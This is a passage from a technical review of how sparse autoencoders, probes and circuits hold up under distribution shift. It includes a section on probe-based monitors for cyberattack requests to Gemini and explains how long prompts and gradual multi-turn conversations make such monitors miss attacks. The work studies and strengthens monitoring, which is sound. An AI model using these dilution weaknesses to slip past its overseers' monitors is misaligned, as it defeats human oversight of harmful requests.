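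Here, s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, so the first term is 1 for a typical activation. In the second term, pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which feature i is active. Rare features have large weights, features active on half the examples have a weight of 0, and more common features have negative weights.

Suppose an SAE has two features. The first is active on 20% of training examples and has weight log 4, or about 1.39. The second is active on 1% and has weight log 99, or about 4.60. For a correctly spelled word, let the error equal the median and the feature strengths be 2 and 0. The energy is 1 + 2 × 1.39 = 3.8. For the misspelled version, let the error be 1.5 times the median and the feature strengths be 2 and 1. The energy is then 1.5 + 2.8 + 4.6 = 8.9, and most of the increase comes from the rare feature.

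The formula adds up the strengths of features rather than counting them. If the first feature's strength doubled to 4 on the correctly spelled word, the energy would rise from 3.8 to 6.5 without any new feature. Many new features could also add very little energy if each was only weakly active.

### Results for the small model

Suresh and colleagues counted how many different features were active anywhere in a story, using activations from layer 6. They used 50 stories and placed typing errors in 50 random ways at each error rate. The count rose almost linearly with the error rate, and was nearly 30% higher when every word contained an error. Different errors could each activate a few unusual features at different points in the story, so the number of features active at each character need not have risen by 30%.

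The average energy rose from 527.9 for correct stories to 568.7 for stories with errors in half their words. The next table gives the AUC-ROC for telling misspelled stories from correct ones, with Mahalanobis distance and entropy for comparison. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average familiar activation, relative to how much familiar activations vary in each direction. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty.

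| Score | 20% of words misspelled | 80% of words misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score did best, but Mahalanobis distance came fairly close without an SAE. The shift therefore shows clearly in the activations, whether or not an SAE divides them into features.

SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. Suresh and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other starting points and got nearly identical results, which suggests that the score doesn't depend on what any single feature represents. For the same reason, the score only weakly supports their description of the additional features as "spurious concepts". The small model can't have learned a feature for misspelled words, but a model trained on the web might well have one, and it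 would be correct for that feature to activate on a misspelled word.

The score also mixes different kinds of shift. Shakespeare's works had an average energy of 600.4, and more modern poems averaged 558.0. By this measure, correctly spelled Shakespeare is further from TinyStories than a children's story with errors in half its words, even though the misspelled story keeps most of its meaning. A researcher therefore cannot use the energy score alone to decide whether a perturbation preserved the content.

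Changes in the set of active features are also ambiguous. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the features active on original and altered prompts and found that changing a prompt's context or wrapper affected the set more than two local edits did, but new features may simply reflect new content.

### Models with unknown training data

Suresh and colleagues next tested models whose training data they could not inspect, using MMLU questions with the same kinds of errors added. With errors in 5% of words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. They also tested two OpenAI models in August 2025. Accuracy fell from 82.10% to 74.85% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.26% to 86.45% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In most of its reasoning texts, GPT-5-thinking-nano appeared to have detected the error, so detection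 did not always prevent a wrong answer.

Text with typing errors differs less from these models' training data than from the small model's. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that Llama's training data probably contained many such errors, so the drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the text was unlike that data.

Memorisation may explain part of the fall. If Llama has memorised some MMLU questions with their answers, one wrong letter might disrupt its recall even if it could still understand the question. To control for this, Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions from training data. Llama's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3% with errors in 75% of words. The difference between the benchmarks is large, though they call the trend "somewhat dampened". Llama lost 7.4 points on MMLU-CF with three-quarters of the words misspelled, and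 more than twice as many on MMLU with one word in twenty misspelled. Its lower starting score on MMLU-CF doesn't explain this difference. If guessing gives 25% on both benchmarks, Llama lost 26% of its advantage over guessing on MMLU-CF and 38% on MMLU. But the benchmarks contain different questions, so the comparison cannot establish that memorisation is the cause.

As in the experiment by Haller and colleagues, some errors may have changed the meaning of the text. Suresh and colleagues left numerals unchanged for this reason, but a wrong letter can also change the meaning. Capitalizing one letter turns "Co", the symbol for cobalt, into "CO", carbon monoxide, and hitting a nearby key can replace the variable x with c.

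The number of active features in Llama rose with the number of typing errors, by up to 10.2% on MMLU-CF. But Llama's tokens are pieces of words, so a misspelled question usually has more of them, and a longer sequence has more opportunities to activate a new feature. The small model avoided this confound. Comparing misspelled questions with correct ones of the same length in tokens would help separate the effect of the errors from the effect of length.

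Even a clean count would not show that the additional features cause wrong answers. Accuracy and feature count both depend on the rate of typing errors, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. A better test would hold that rate fixed and measure whether Llama more often fails the questions that activate more additional features.

Suresh and colleagues did try changing the features, using Spoken-SQuAD, a set of questions about passages transcribed by speech recognition software, which makes mistakes such as substituting one word for another. They fine-tuned Llama so that its SAE features on these passages moved towards the average for the correct versions. Accuracy on the faulty transcripts rose from 49.45% to 58.33%, but accuracy on the correct passages also rose, from 59.97% to 67.88%, so the gap narrowed only from 10.5 to 9.6 points. Most of the benefit was therefore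 not specific to faulty text, and the result gives little reason to think that unusual features caused the original gap.

### The SAE has its own reference distribution

In the small experiment, Suresh and colleagues trained the model and its SAE on the same stories, so text far from the SAE's training data was also far from the model's. For Llama, they used an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The median error s and the frequencies pᵢ in the energy score come from the SAE's training data, which for Llama is those conversations.

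This can distort the score in either direction. Suppose a feature responds to the wording of legal contracts, which is common on the web but rare in chats. The score would weight that feature heavily and make contracts look unfamiliar to Llama, even if Llama had been trained on millions of them. Typing errors, however, are probably common in chat messages, so the score may understate how unusual they are in edited text.

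On TinyStories, Llama's average energy rose from 771.8 to 858.9 when 80% of words had errors, but the scores for correct and misspelled stories overlapped more than in the small model. Suresh and colleagues attribute the overlap to Llama's larger and more varied training data. The chat data used to train the SAE could also explain it, because an SAE trained on misspelled messages should reconstruct misspelled stories better. Training a second SAE for the same layer of Llama on ordinary web text would show how much the scores depend on the SAE's training data.

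Work on images can avoid this problem, because researchers often know exactly what a classifier was trained on. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained SAEs on a classifier's activations for the ImageNet-1K images it was trained on. They then compared each new image's features with the average features of its predicted class. On images from eight other datasets, their method had an average AUC-ROC of 0.924 with one classifier, compared with 0.894 for the best existing method. With a second classifier, the lead was smaller, at 0.896 to 0.893. The SAEs always kept a fixed number of features active, so the method relied on which features were active and how strongly.

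For language models, the closest equivalent would be an open model such as OLMo, with an SAE trained on a sample of the public corpus Dolma. The energy score would then measure shift relative to nearly the same data the model was trained on.

### When the tool under test also defines the shift

Another problem is that a test of how well SAEs work under shift can be circular if researchers use an SAE to measure the shift. Suppose they sort texts by energy, call the top tenth out-of-distribution, and find that the SAE reconstructs those texts badly. Reconstruction error is part of the energy score, so they have largely selected the texts for the result they report.

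Suresh and colleagues avoid this in their main experiments by setting the error rate without using the SAE. In another experiment, they sorted misspelled stories into ten groups by energy, fine-tuned a copy of the small model on each group, and measured each copy's prediction loss on new misspelled stories of every energy level. Training on stories above the 70th percentile gave a loss more than 3% lower than training on the bottom tenth. The energy formula does not include this loss, so the result is independent evidence that the score identifies text the model can learn more from. The benefit was fairly minimal for Llama.

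To test an SAE, researchers need a measure of shift that does not involve it. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, created one for a small network with 128 inputs. The reference inputs were random numbers with equal variance in every direction. For the shifted inputs, they rotated and rescaled the covariance by an amount set by a severity s between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the median s above). With two inputs, for example, the variances might change from 1 and 1 to 1.8 and 0.2 along tilted axes. They kept the total variance constant so that larger inputs could not explain a larger error.

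They trained an SAE at severity 0 and left it unchanged as severity increased. To compare its learned directions with those the network used, they found the r directions that carried most of the network's activation. They did the same for the SAE's feature directions, and defined the faithfulness gap as

Δ = ‖Π_OOD − Π_SAE‖,

where each Π is the matrix that projects a vector onto one of the two sets of directions, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If r = 1 and the two directions differ by an angle θ, then Δ = √2 sin θ. The gap is 0 if they coincide and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. As severity rose from 0 to 1, the gap grew steadily and the SAE's reconstruction error rose with it. Lim and colleagues had fixed the severity on the inputs beforehand, so this decline is a finding and not a consequence of how they defined the shift.

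They then adjusted the SAE's feature directions to fit activations from the shifted inputs, without changing the network or which features each input activated. The reconstruction error stayed nearly constant across all severities. The error had therefore risen mostly because the SAE's directions were outdated, not because the shifted activations were inherently much harder to describe. Similarly, a high energy score may mean that Llama processes a text in an unusual way, or only that the SAE's directions fit chats better than they fit that text.

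The evidence from real language models is less consistent. Lim and colleagues also removed the 32 most important features and measured how much the model's score for its predicted token fell, as a share of the fall from removing all the features. A higher share means that those 32 features matter more to the output. They applied this test to transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reconstruct a layer's output from its input.

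| Test text | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| New text from the training corpus | 1.011 | 0.746 |
| Web text from after the model's training | 1.017 | 1.091 |
| Financial filings | 1.025 | 0.828 |
| Prompts designed to induce false statements | 0.737 | 1.021 |

The unadjusted transcoder for GPT-2 lost faithfulness only on the last kind of text, and the one for Pythia scored higher on every shifted set than on familiar text. These sets also differ in ways other than unfamiliarity; for example, a financial filing may have a more predictable next word than a web page, and that alone could affect the score. In the small network, by contrast, Lim and colleagues could change the severity of the shift while keeping the network and the total variance of its inputs the same.

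## Shift relative to the data a probe was trained on

In this section, out-of-distribution (OOD) data means data unlike what a probe was trained on, whether or not the model saw similar data in its own training. The probes stay fixed, as in a monitor that is trained once and left running. Haller and colleagues instead trained new probes on every altered dataset.

### Eight altered datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether probes built on SAE features transfer better than ordinary probes. If each feature represents a concept people can understand, a probe that uses a few features might depend less on incidental patterns in its training examples. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, ran them through Google's Gemma-2-9B, and used shifted test sets for eight of the datasets.

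The ordinary probe was a logistic regression on the model's whole activation at the last token, in layer 20. The SAE probe used an SAE with about 131,000 features, of which 114 were active on average. Kantamneni and colleagues ranked each feature zᵢ by

|average of zᵢ over positive examples − average of zᵢ over negative examples|,

kept the features with the largest differences, and fitted a logistic regression on those. They trained both probes on the original data and tested them on 300 shifted examples per dataset. Elsewhere in the study they let validation data decide which probe to use. Here the validation data resembled the training set and not the test set, so they compared one fixed probe of each kind.

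| Question for the probe | Change in the test set | Does the label rule survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | Harder examples from GLUE-X | Only if both sets use the same standard |
| Does one text entail another? | Harder examples from GLUE-X | Probably |
| Does the text contain "living room"? | Translation into French | As a concept, not as a phrase |
| Does it contain "social security"? | Another language | As a concept, if the institutions match |
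| Does it contain "control group"? | Another language | As a concept |
| Is this historical figure male? | Altered names or cartoon characters | Mostly |
| Is the figure American? | Altered names or cartoon characters | Unclear for many characters |
| Is the figure a politician? | Altered names or cartoon characters | Doubtful for characters |

Logistic regression generalised better overall. Kantamneni and colleagues note that the SAE probe did poorly on the living-room, entailment and politician datasets. Logistic regression was also slightly ahead without any shift, so showing that SAE probes are more sensitive to shift would require comparing how far each probe's score fell. The politician task was hard even on unshifted data, where logistic regression reached an AUC-ROC of only 0.750, compared with 0.990 for the question about Americans. The shift experiment also covers only one SAE and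 one model, because Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their other main tests on Llama 3.1 8B but not this one.

### Cartoon characters, translations and grammar

Kantamneni and colleagues describe all eight changes as covariate shift, but they report no check that the labels still follow the same rule afterwards.

Changing how a name is written doesn't change the correct labels. Abraham Lincoln is still male, American and a politician if his name appears in capitals. Replacing him with a cartoon character is riskier, because the labels then depend on a story, and some are clearer than others. Most characters have a clear gender, but nationality is harder to label. Winnie-the-Pooh is English in the story, but an American studio made the best-known cartoons, and a labeller could go by either.

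"Politician" is the least secure of the three. Simba in *The Lion King* rules a kingdom, and the labeller has to decide whether that makes him a politician. Historical monarchs raise the same problem, but the probe can learn the labeller's decision about them from the training examples, which include no characters like Simba. A probe's answer might therefore be scored as wrong even if its concept of a politician generalises well. Even where the label is clear, the model has to recall the plot of a cartoon instead of a biography, so the task mechanism may change as well.

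A different problem with the translated datasets is that two rules fit the English training data, just as counting and nesting both fitted the training strings of Li and colleagues. Taken literally, the rule is that the text contains the English words "living room". A French sentence can satisfy that only by quoting them, so the test makes sense only if the rule was always "mentions a living room". The experimenters chose between the two rules afterwards.

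Many of the original grammar labels are disputed. For example, "An example of these substances be tobacco" is labeled "grammatical". Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and the majority judgment differed from the label in 25% of cases. An earlier check with native speakers found 13% disagreement. If the harder test set follows a stricter standard, part of any drop in probe performance there comes from the change of standard.

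### A feature that responds only to English

Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations for the SAE probes' failures. The probes might rely on features that happened to correlate with the label in training, or they might use the right features, but those features might not generalize to the shifted data.

To test the first explanation, they took the eight top features for each of the three weak datasets, used one language model to describe each feature and another to rank the descriptions by relevance, and then removed the least relevant features. Going from eight features to one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for living rooms and 0.052 for entailment. For politicians, they report an increase of 0.077 in the main text, but they also conclude there that the task needs all eight features, and they write in an appendix that pruning failed, so the figure is presumably a decrease.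 The gains are small. With 300 examples split evenly between the classes, the standard error of a single AUC near 0.64 is about 0.03, although the difference between the two probes is somewhat more precise because both were tested on the same examples.

The second explanation fits the living-room dataset well. One feature, described as mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English test sentences and 0.64 on French ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

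A feature that never activated on the French sentences would score exactly 0.5, so something in the full sentences must still have activated this feature. The feature ranked least relevant, described as objects and materials in scientific experiments, scored 0.65 on the same sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the descriptions need improvement or that the French test set contains an accidental clue. If there is such a clue, it may have helped the ordinary probe too.

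The two explanations also overlap. A feature for "living room, in English" reliably indicates living rooms as long as every sentence is in English, so the fitting data could not reveal that the feature is only a correlate of the concept. Where logistic regression did better on the same activations, the information was still in the model, but the selected SAE features did not capture it.

### Familiar concepts in an unfamiliar pair

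Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, offer a general account of such failures and test it on artificial data, where nobody can dispute the labels. They assume that an activation y is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept:

y = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

There are more concepts than dimensions, a condition known as superposition, but only a few are active at a time.

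In the simplest version, there are three concepts and every input contains two of them. The training data include concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together. The test data pair concepts 1 and 3, which both appear in training but never together. The label is "true" if z₁ > 0.5 in both training and testing.

A linear probe that is always right in training can fail when concepts occur in a new combination. Suppose three concepts have directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (−1, −1), with strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃ between 0 and 1. Concepts 1 and 3 never occur together in training, so the first coordinate of the activation is z₁ if concept 1 is present and −z₃ if concept 3 is. A probe that answers "true" whenever this coordinate exceeds 0.5 therefore always identifies correctly whether z₁ exceeds 0.5. But if concepts 1 and 3 occur together with strengths 0.9 and 0.6, the activation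 is (0.9 − 0.6, −0.6) = (0.3, −0.6), and the probe answers "false" although z₁ is 0.9.

No other combination of at most two concepts with positive strengths gives (0.3, −0.6), so the activation still determines the correct answer and the change is a true covariate shift. However, finding the answer requires a nonlinear rule, which the probe did not need to learn to fit its training data.

With three concepts, the shortcut is to track concept 3, whose presence in training always means that concept 1 is absent. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe the shortcut as tracking concept 2, which always accompanies concept 1 in training. This can't be quite right, because concept 2 is present in every training example and so doesn't help a probe tell whether concept 1 is present. In their larger experiments, concept 1 appears only with partners from the first half of the list in training and only with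 partners from the second half in testing, so any concept from the second half is a misleading sign that concept 1 is absent.

These experiments used between 50 and 10,000 concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared SAEs with sparse coding, an older method that takes a set of concept directions and runs a new search for each input to find the strengths that best reconstruct it. The search includes a penalty on active concepts, like the one in SAE training.

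Barin-Pacela and colleagues then trained the same kind of logistic probe on the output of each method. When they supplied the true directions, accuracy on new combinations was about 0.97 at every size, which shows that the task is solvable. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding with learned directions reached 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe on the raw activations. SAE features were not consistently better than raw activations at any size.

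The SAE's encoder computes all the features in a single pass and might be tuned to the combinations it saw in training. To test whether this caused the failure, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAE's directions and replaced its encoder with the search. Recovery of the concepts did not meaningfully improve, so the main problem was the directions. Training the SAEs on more data did not fix it either. Sparse coding also learned inaccurate directions at larger sizes. With 5,000 concepts, the cosine similarity between its learned directions and the true ones was only about 0.25, where 1 would mean identical directions, and sparse coding performed worse than the linear probe.

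The account fits the living-room feature if the SAE merged two concepts, "living room" and "English", into one direction, but it remains a conjecture for language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on eight text datasets, where sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy, the linear probe 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. But that test was in-distribution, because they knew of no public natural-language benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts.

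### Longer prompts and more turns

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes on the kinds of traffic a monitor would have to handle. They trained the probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Users can submit prompts of up to about a million tokens, but training on such prompts is expensive, so the researchers trained most probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones. They also tested multi-turn conversations, which were rare in the training set (41 multi-turn attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones).

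To make a harmless long prompt, they took a real coding request, had Gemini recall related public code, and placed that code before or after the request until the prompt was close to the maximum length. These prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. For long attacks, they put a harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last block of code. They removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because their harmful requests also appeared in the short training data. The multi-turn attacks were synthetic conversations that began innocently and became malicious. The harmless counterparts discussed security in a similar way but never became malicious.

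The table gives error rates in percent. The last row is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the prompt.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
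| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 |

The averaging linear probe missed 13.7% of new short attacks and nearly all long ones. The label rule still applies to the long prompts, since a request for an attack is still one when code surrounds it, and Gemini recognised 94% of these requests. The probe fails because a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about one nine-thousandth of a prompt with 900,000 other tokens, so it barely changes the average.

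An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but a long enough input still dilutes them. Suppose a request has 100 tokens, each with 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. The request gets 94% of the total weight when there are 1,000 ordinary tokens, but only 1.6% when there are 900,000.

The second row of the table shows that the learned direction still worked on long prompts. That linear probe is trained on averages in the usual way, but after training, the highest value of a moving average replaces the overall average. This lowers its miss rate on long attacks to 1.7% without any long training examples. It also causes more false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce one high value. If each token of harmless code had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering the alarm, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger it 59% of the time. Kramár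 and colleagues got a better balance between misses and false alarms by taking an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and using the highest. Adding long prompts to the training data worked about as well, but raised the cost of training 22-fold.

The multi-turn results are harder to interpret. A conversation that turns malicious gradually may contain no single passage that reveals the malice, so the task has changed along with the format. Training on long prompts lowered the attention probe's miss rate only from 35.9% to 29.3%, which suggests that length is not the main obstacle. The test also probably included only 61 harmless conversations, since the error rates on them are all multiples of 1/61, so each false alarm adds 1.6 percentage points.

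The rates also depend on the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set on short prompts. The moving-average probe catches almost all multi-turn attacks but also flags three-quarters of the harmless conversations. It may still rank attacks above harmless conversations fairly well and need only a higher threshold. AUC, the metric Kantamneni and colleagues use, would show how well it ranks them. But a deployed monitor needs a threshold, and nobody will have labelled examples of every new kind of traffic to reset it with.

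### What each kind of test can establish

The artificial data offer the most control. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know which combinations are missing, the labels are correct by construction, and the result with the true directions proves that the activations contain the answer. When a linear probe or an SAE fails there, the cause must be the method. The weakness is the assumption that real activations are sums of sparse concepts. If they are not, we can infer little about Gemma or Gemini from the failure.

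Edited datasets use real language and a real model, but a single edit changes several things. Translation changes the words, their order and how the tokeniser splits them. Replacing a statesman with a cartoon character changes how famous the subject is, what kind of text mentions him and sometimes whether the question applies. A low score could come from the labels, the model or the probe, as with the correctness probes on Llama-3. The living-room result is informative because Kantamneni and colleagues also examined the feature, since the aggregate comparison alone would not have identified the cause.

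Tests based on expected use estimate how many attacks a monitor would miss, which is what a company deploying one cares about most. They are only as realistic as the forecast behind them. Kramár and colleagues' long prompts consist of code that a model recalled, at nearly the maximum length, and real attackers may write something quite different. The results also don't show at what length the averaging probe begins to fail, because the attacks were either under 10,000 tokens or close to a million. Placing the same request in prompts of steadily increasing length would show this, and would make the test more controlled, as artificial tests are.

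Researchers could also apply the design with withheld combinations to ordinary language. They could fit a probe for mentions of living rooms on English sentences that do and don't mention one and on French sentences that don't, then test it on French sentences that do. Only the combination of French and living rooms would be new. This would be a demanding test because every French sentence in the fitting data would be labelled "no".

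## Changed prompts and circuits: does the model keep its mechanism?

A circuit is a more detailed hypothesis about a model than a probe is, because it specifies which components carry out a behaviour and how they connect. Researchers can therefore use circuits to ask whether a model solves a task the same way when the prompt changes. In this section, a shift is a difference from the prompts on which researchers found the circuit.

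The usual example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Huang and colleagues also used with Llama-3. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". The test has four steps:

1. Generate prompts from one template and find the connections between components, called edges, that matter most to the answer. These edges form circuit A.
2. Do the same for a second template, for example one that mentions John first. This gives circuit B.
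3. Run each circuit on new prompts from the second template, with all other edges ablated, which means overwritten with averages or with values from other prompts.
4. Compare both results with the full model.

The comparison usually relies on the logit difference, the model's log-probability for "Mary" minus that for "John". If it is 3.0 for the full model, 2.7 for circuit B and 1.5 for circuit A, the simplest measure of faithfulness, which divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, gives 0.9 for B and 0.5 for A. Circuit A then lacks something that the model uses on the second template. Researchers also compare the circuits' edges by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 60 in common, have a similarity of 60/140, or 0.43.

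### Repeating the other name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) described a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The circuit seemed to follow a simple algorithm: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others use this signal to suppress attention to that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

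Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this circuit on prompts that should defeat the algorithm. They added short sentences that also repeat Mary's name, and measured logit differences on 200 prompts of each kind.

| Sentences added before "John gave a drink to" | GPT-2 | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
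| None | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary was happy." | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench." | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Whether the task stays the same depends on how one states it. If the rule is "name the person who isn't giving", the answer is still Mary, but if it is "give the name that occurs once", the altered prompts have no answer. Like the bracket strings of Li and colleagues, the altered prompts therefore separate two rules that agree on the original ones. A logit difference of 2.12 means that GPT-2 still gives Mary about 89% of the probability it assigns to the two names, so it cannot rely only on discarding repeated names.

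The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain, which Nainani and colleagues traced to the way they tested it. The original prompts never repeat Mary's name, so the circuit contains a route from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary". On the altered prompts, ablation replaces the signal from the second "Mary" with an average. The circuit therefore detects only the repetition of John's name, so it suppresses John and outputs Mary. In the full model both signals get through, and one of the suppressing heads divides its attention between the two names. Nainani and colleagues call the circuit's behaviour S2 Hacking, after the second mention of the subject, John.

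The circuit's high score is therefore not evidence that GPT-2 keeps its mechanism. The new circuits that Nainani and colleagues found for the altered prompts are better evidence. These circuits contained every component of the original, and their edge overlap with it was 92% with one added sentence and 85% with two. The new edges came from the additional words. GPT-2 apparently reuses the same heads but feeds them information that the original circuit leaves out.

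### Circuits that fail on other variants

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran the test on a larger scale and reached a less favourable result. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must output what box D contains.

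They wrote 32 variants of these tasks and compared variants that differed in one respect, such as the number of people or the order of the names. For each variant they found a circuit on 600 prompts with EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each edge affects the answer, and kept the top 5% of edges. They then tested the circuits on 200 other prompts. Their faithfulness score is

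f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, G the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 matches the full model, and higher scores are possible. A transfer from variant A to variant B fails if A's circuit scores lower on B than B's own circuit does, by more than a margin for sampling noise.

Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. Rai and colleagues treat the seven as their strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms within one task. The table shows four of the IOI comparisons in Llama.

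| Variants A and B | A's circuit on A | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A | B's circuit on B | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gave a drink to" / "was given drink by" | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.88 | Both ways |
| Mary first / John first | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.99 | B to A only |
| Two people / three people | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.98 | B to A only |
| Names / "Person X" and "Person Y" | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.92 | Neither way |

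Of Llama's seven IOI pairs, only the one with the passive version transferred both ways, and it changes the meaning most. Rai and colleagues state that the passive version keeps the roles of giver and recipient, but it reverses them. Mary receives the drink in "John gave a drink to" and gives it in "John was given drink by". The answer is no longer an indirect object, although it is still the name that occurs once. The transfer therefore suggests that the circuits track repetition more than who gives what to whom.

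In the second row, the circuit for prompts with John first scores higher on both variants, and neither circuit scores lower on the other variant than on its own. This still counts as a one-way failure because A's circuit scores lower than B's on B. In the third row, by contrast, the two-person circuit drops from 0.90 to 0.57 when a third person appears. The 86 one-way results include both kinds of case, so without the individual scores they are weak evidence of different mechanisms.

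Circuits failed to transfer between names and letters in either direction in all three models. In GPT-2, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, against 0.83 for the letters' own circuit, and the circuit for letters scored 0.60 on names, against 0.73 for the names' own circuit. Changing names to letters affects more than the vocabulary, because the prompt now ends with "Person", a word that has already occurred three times, each time followed by a letter. A model could use those earlier occurrences to find candidate answers, which it cannot do when the prompt ends with "gave a drink to". The other two-way failures were in Llama, between prompts with three people and prompts with an added sentence about Mary, and in entity binding, between three pairs of prompt types that differed in where the requested item stood in the list. Some of these failures were narrow, such as a shortfall in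 Qwen of 5.9 percentage points, against a noise margin of 5.3.

The test detects only shortfalls, so a circuit that overshoots the full model passes, as the original IOI circuit with a faithfulness of 2.59 would have. Rai and colleagues also tested GPT-2 with an added sentence about Mary, where the two-person circuit scored 0.61 and did not overshoot. This is probably because their edges connect components without specifying word positions. An edge that carries the signal from the second "John" also carries the one from the second "Mary".

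A circuit that is faithful to two sets of prompts may contain two mechanisms rather than one that serves both, as Rai and colleagues showed by mixing two tasks. In Llama, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and a circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size, found on an equal mixture of the two tasks, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 15% were shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both.

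To avoid such mixtures, Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one, then finding a separate circuit for each group. This separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed both ways. For the other pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

### Different edges with the same effect

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that researchers can easily mistake different circuits for different mechanisms. In their main task, copying, the prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. They sorted the vocabulary into four bands by how often each word occurs in The Pile, the Pythia models' public training corpus, and drew every word in a prompt from the same band. The template and the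 rule stay fixed while word frequency changes. They also matched the bands for word length and used only lower-case words.

They searched for circuits in five Pythia models with ACDC, which goes through a model's edges one at a time and removes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a set amount. They ran it on three fresh samples of prompts from each of the four bands and from a mixed control condition, which gave 75 circuits across the five models. The table compares circuits from different samples of one condition with circuits from different conditions. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit's top choice is the target.

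| Pythia model | Edge similarity, same condition | Edge similarity, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the largest model, two circuits for different bands have a similarity of only 0.37, but two circuits for the same band are hardly more alike, and accuracy falls by only two points when a circuit is used on other bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this misleading appearance of specialised mechanisms "phantom specialisation". They suggest that the model has several redundant routes to the same result, and that small differences in the prompts determine which of them ACDC keeps.

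Edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in the models above 70M. ACDC selected these edges separately in each condition, so the result is good evidence for a common core and is hard to explain by a mixture of mechanisms.

Another of their measurements probably shows little more than that whole circuits transfer. They report that adding "band-specific" edges to the edges found in every condition raised the 1.4B model's accuracy by 0.756 on the band the added edges came from and by 0.733 on the others, a ratio of 97%. But 0.756 is the whole difference in accuracy between the common edges and the full circuit, and the same holds in the other four models, so the added edges were probably all the remaining edges of the circuit, including those found in three or four conditions.

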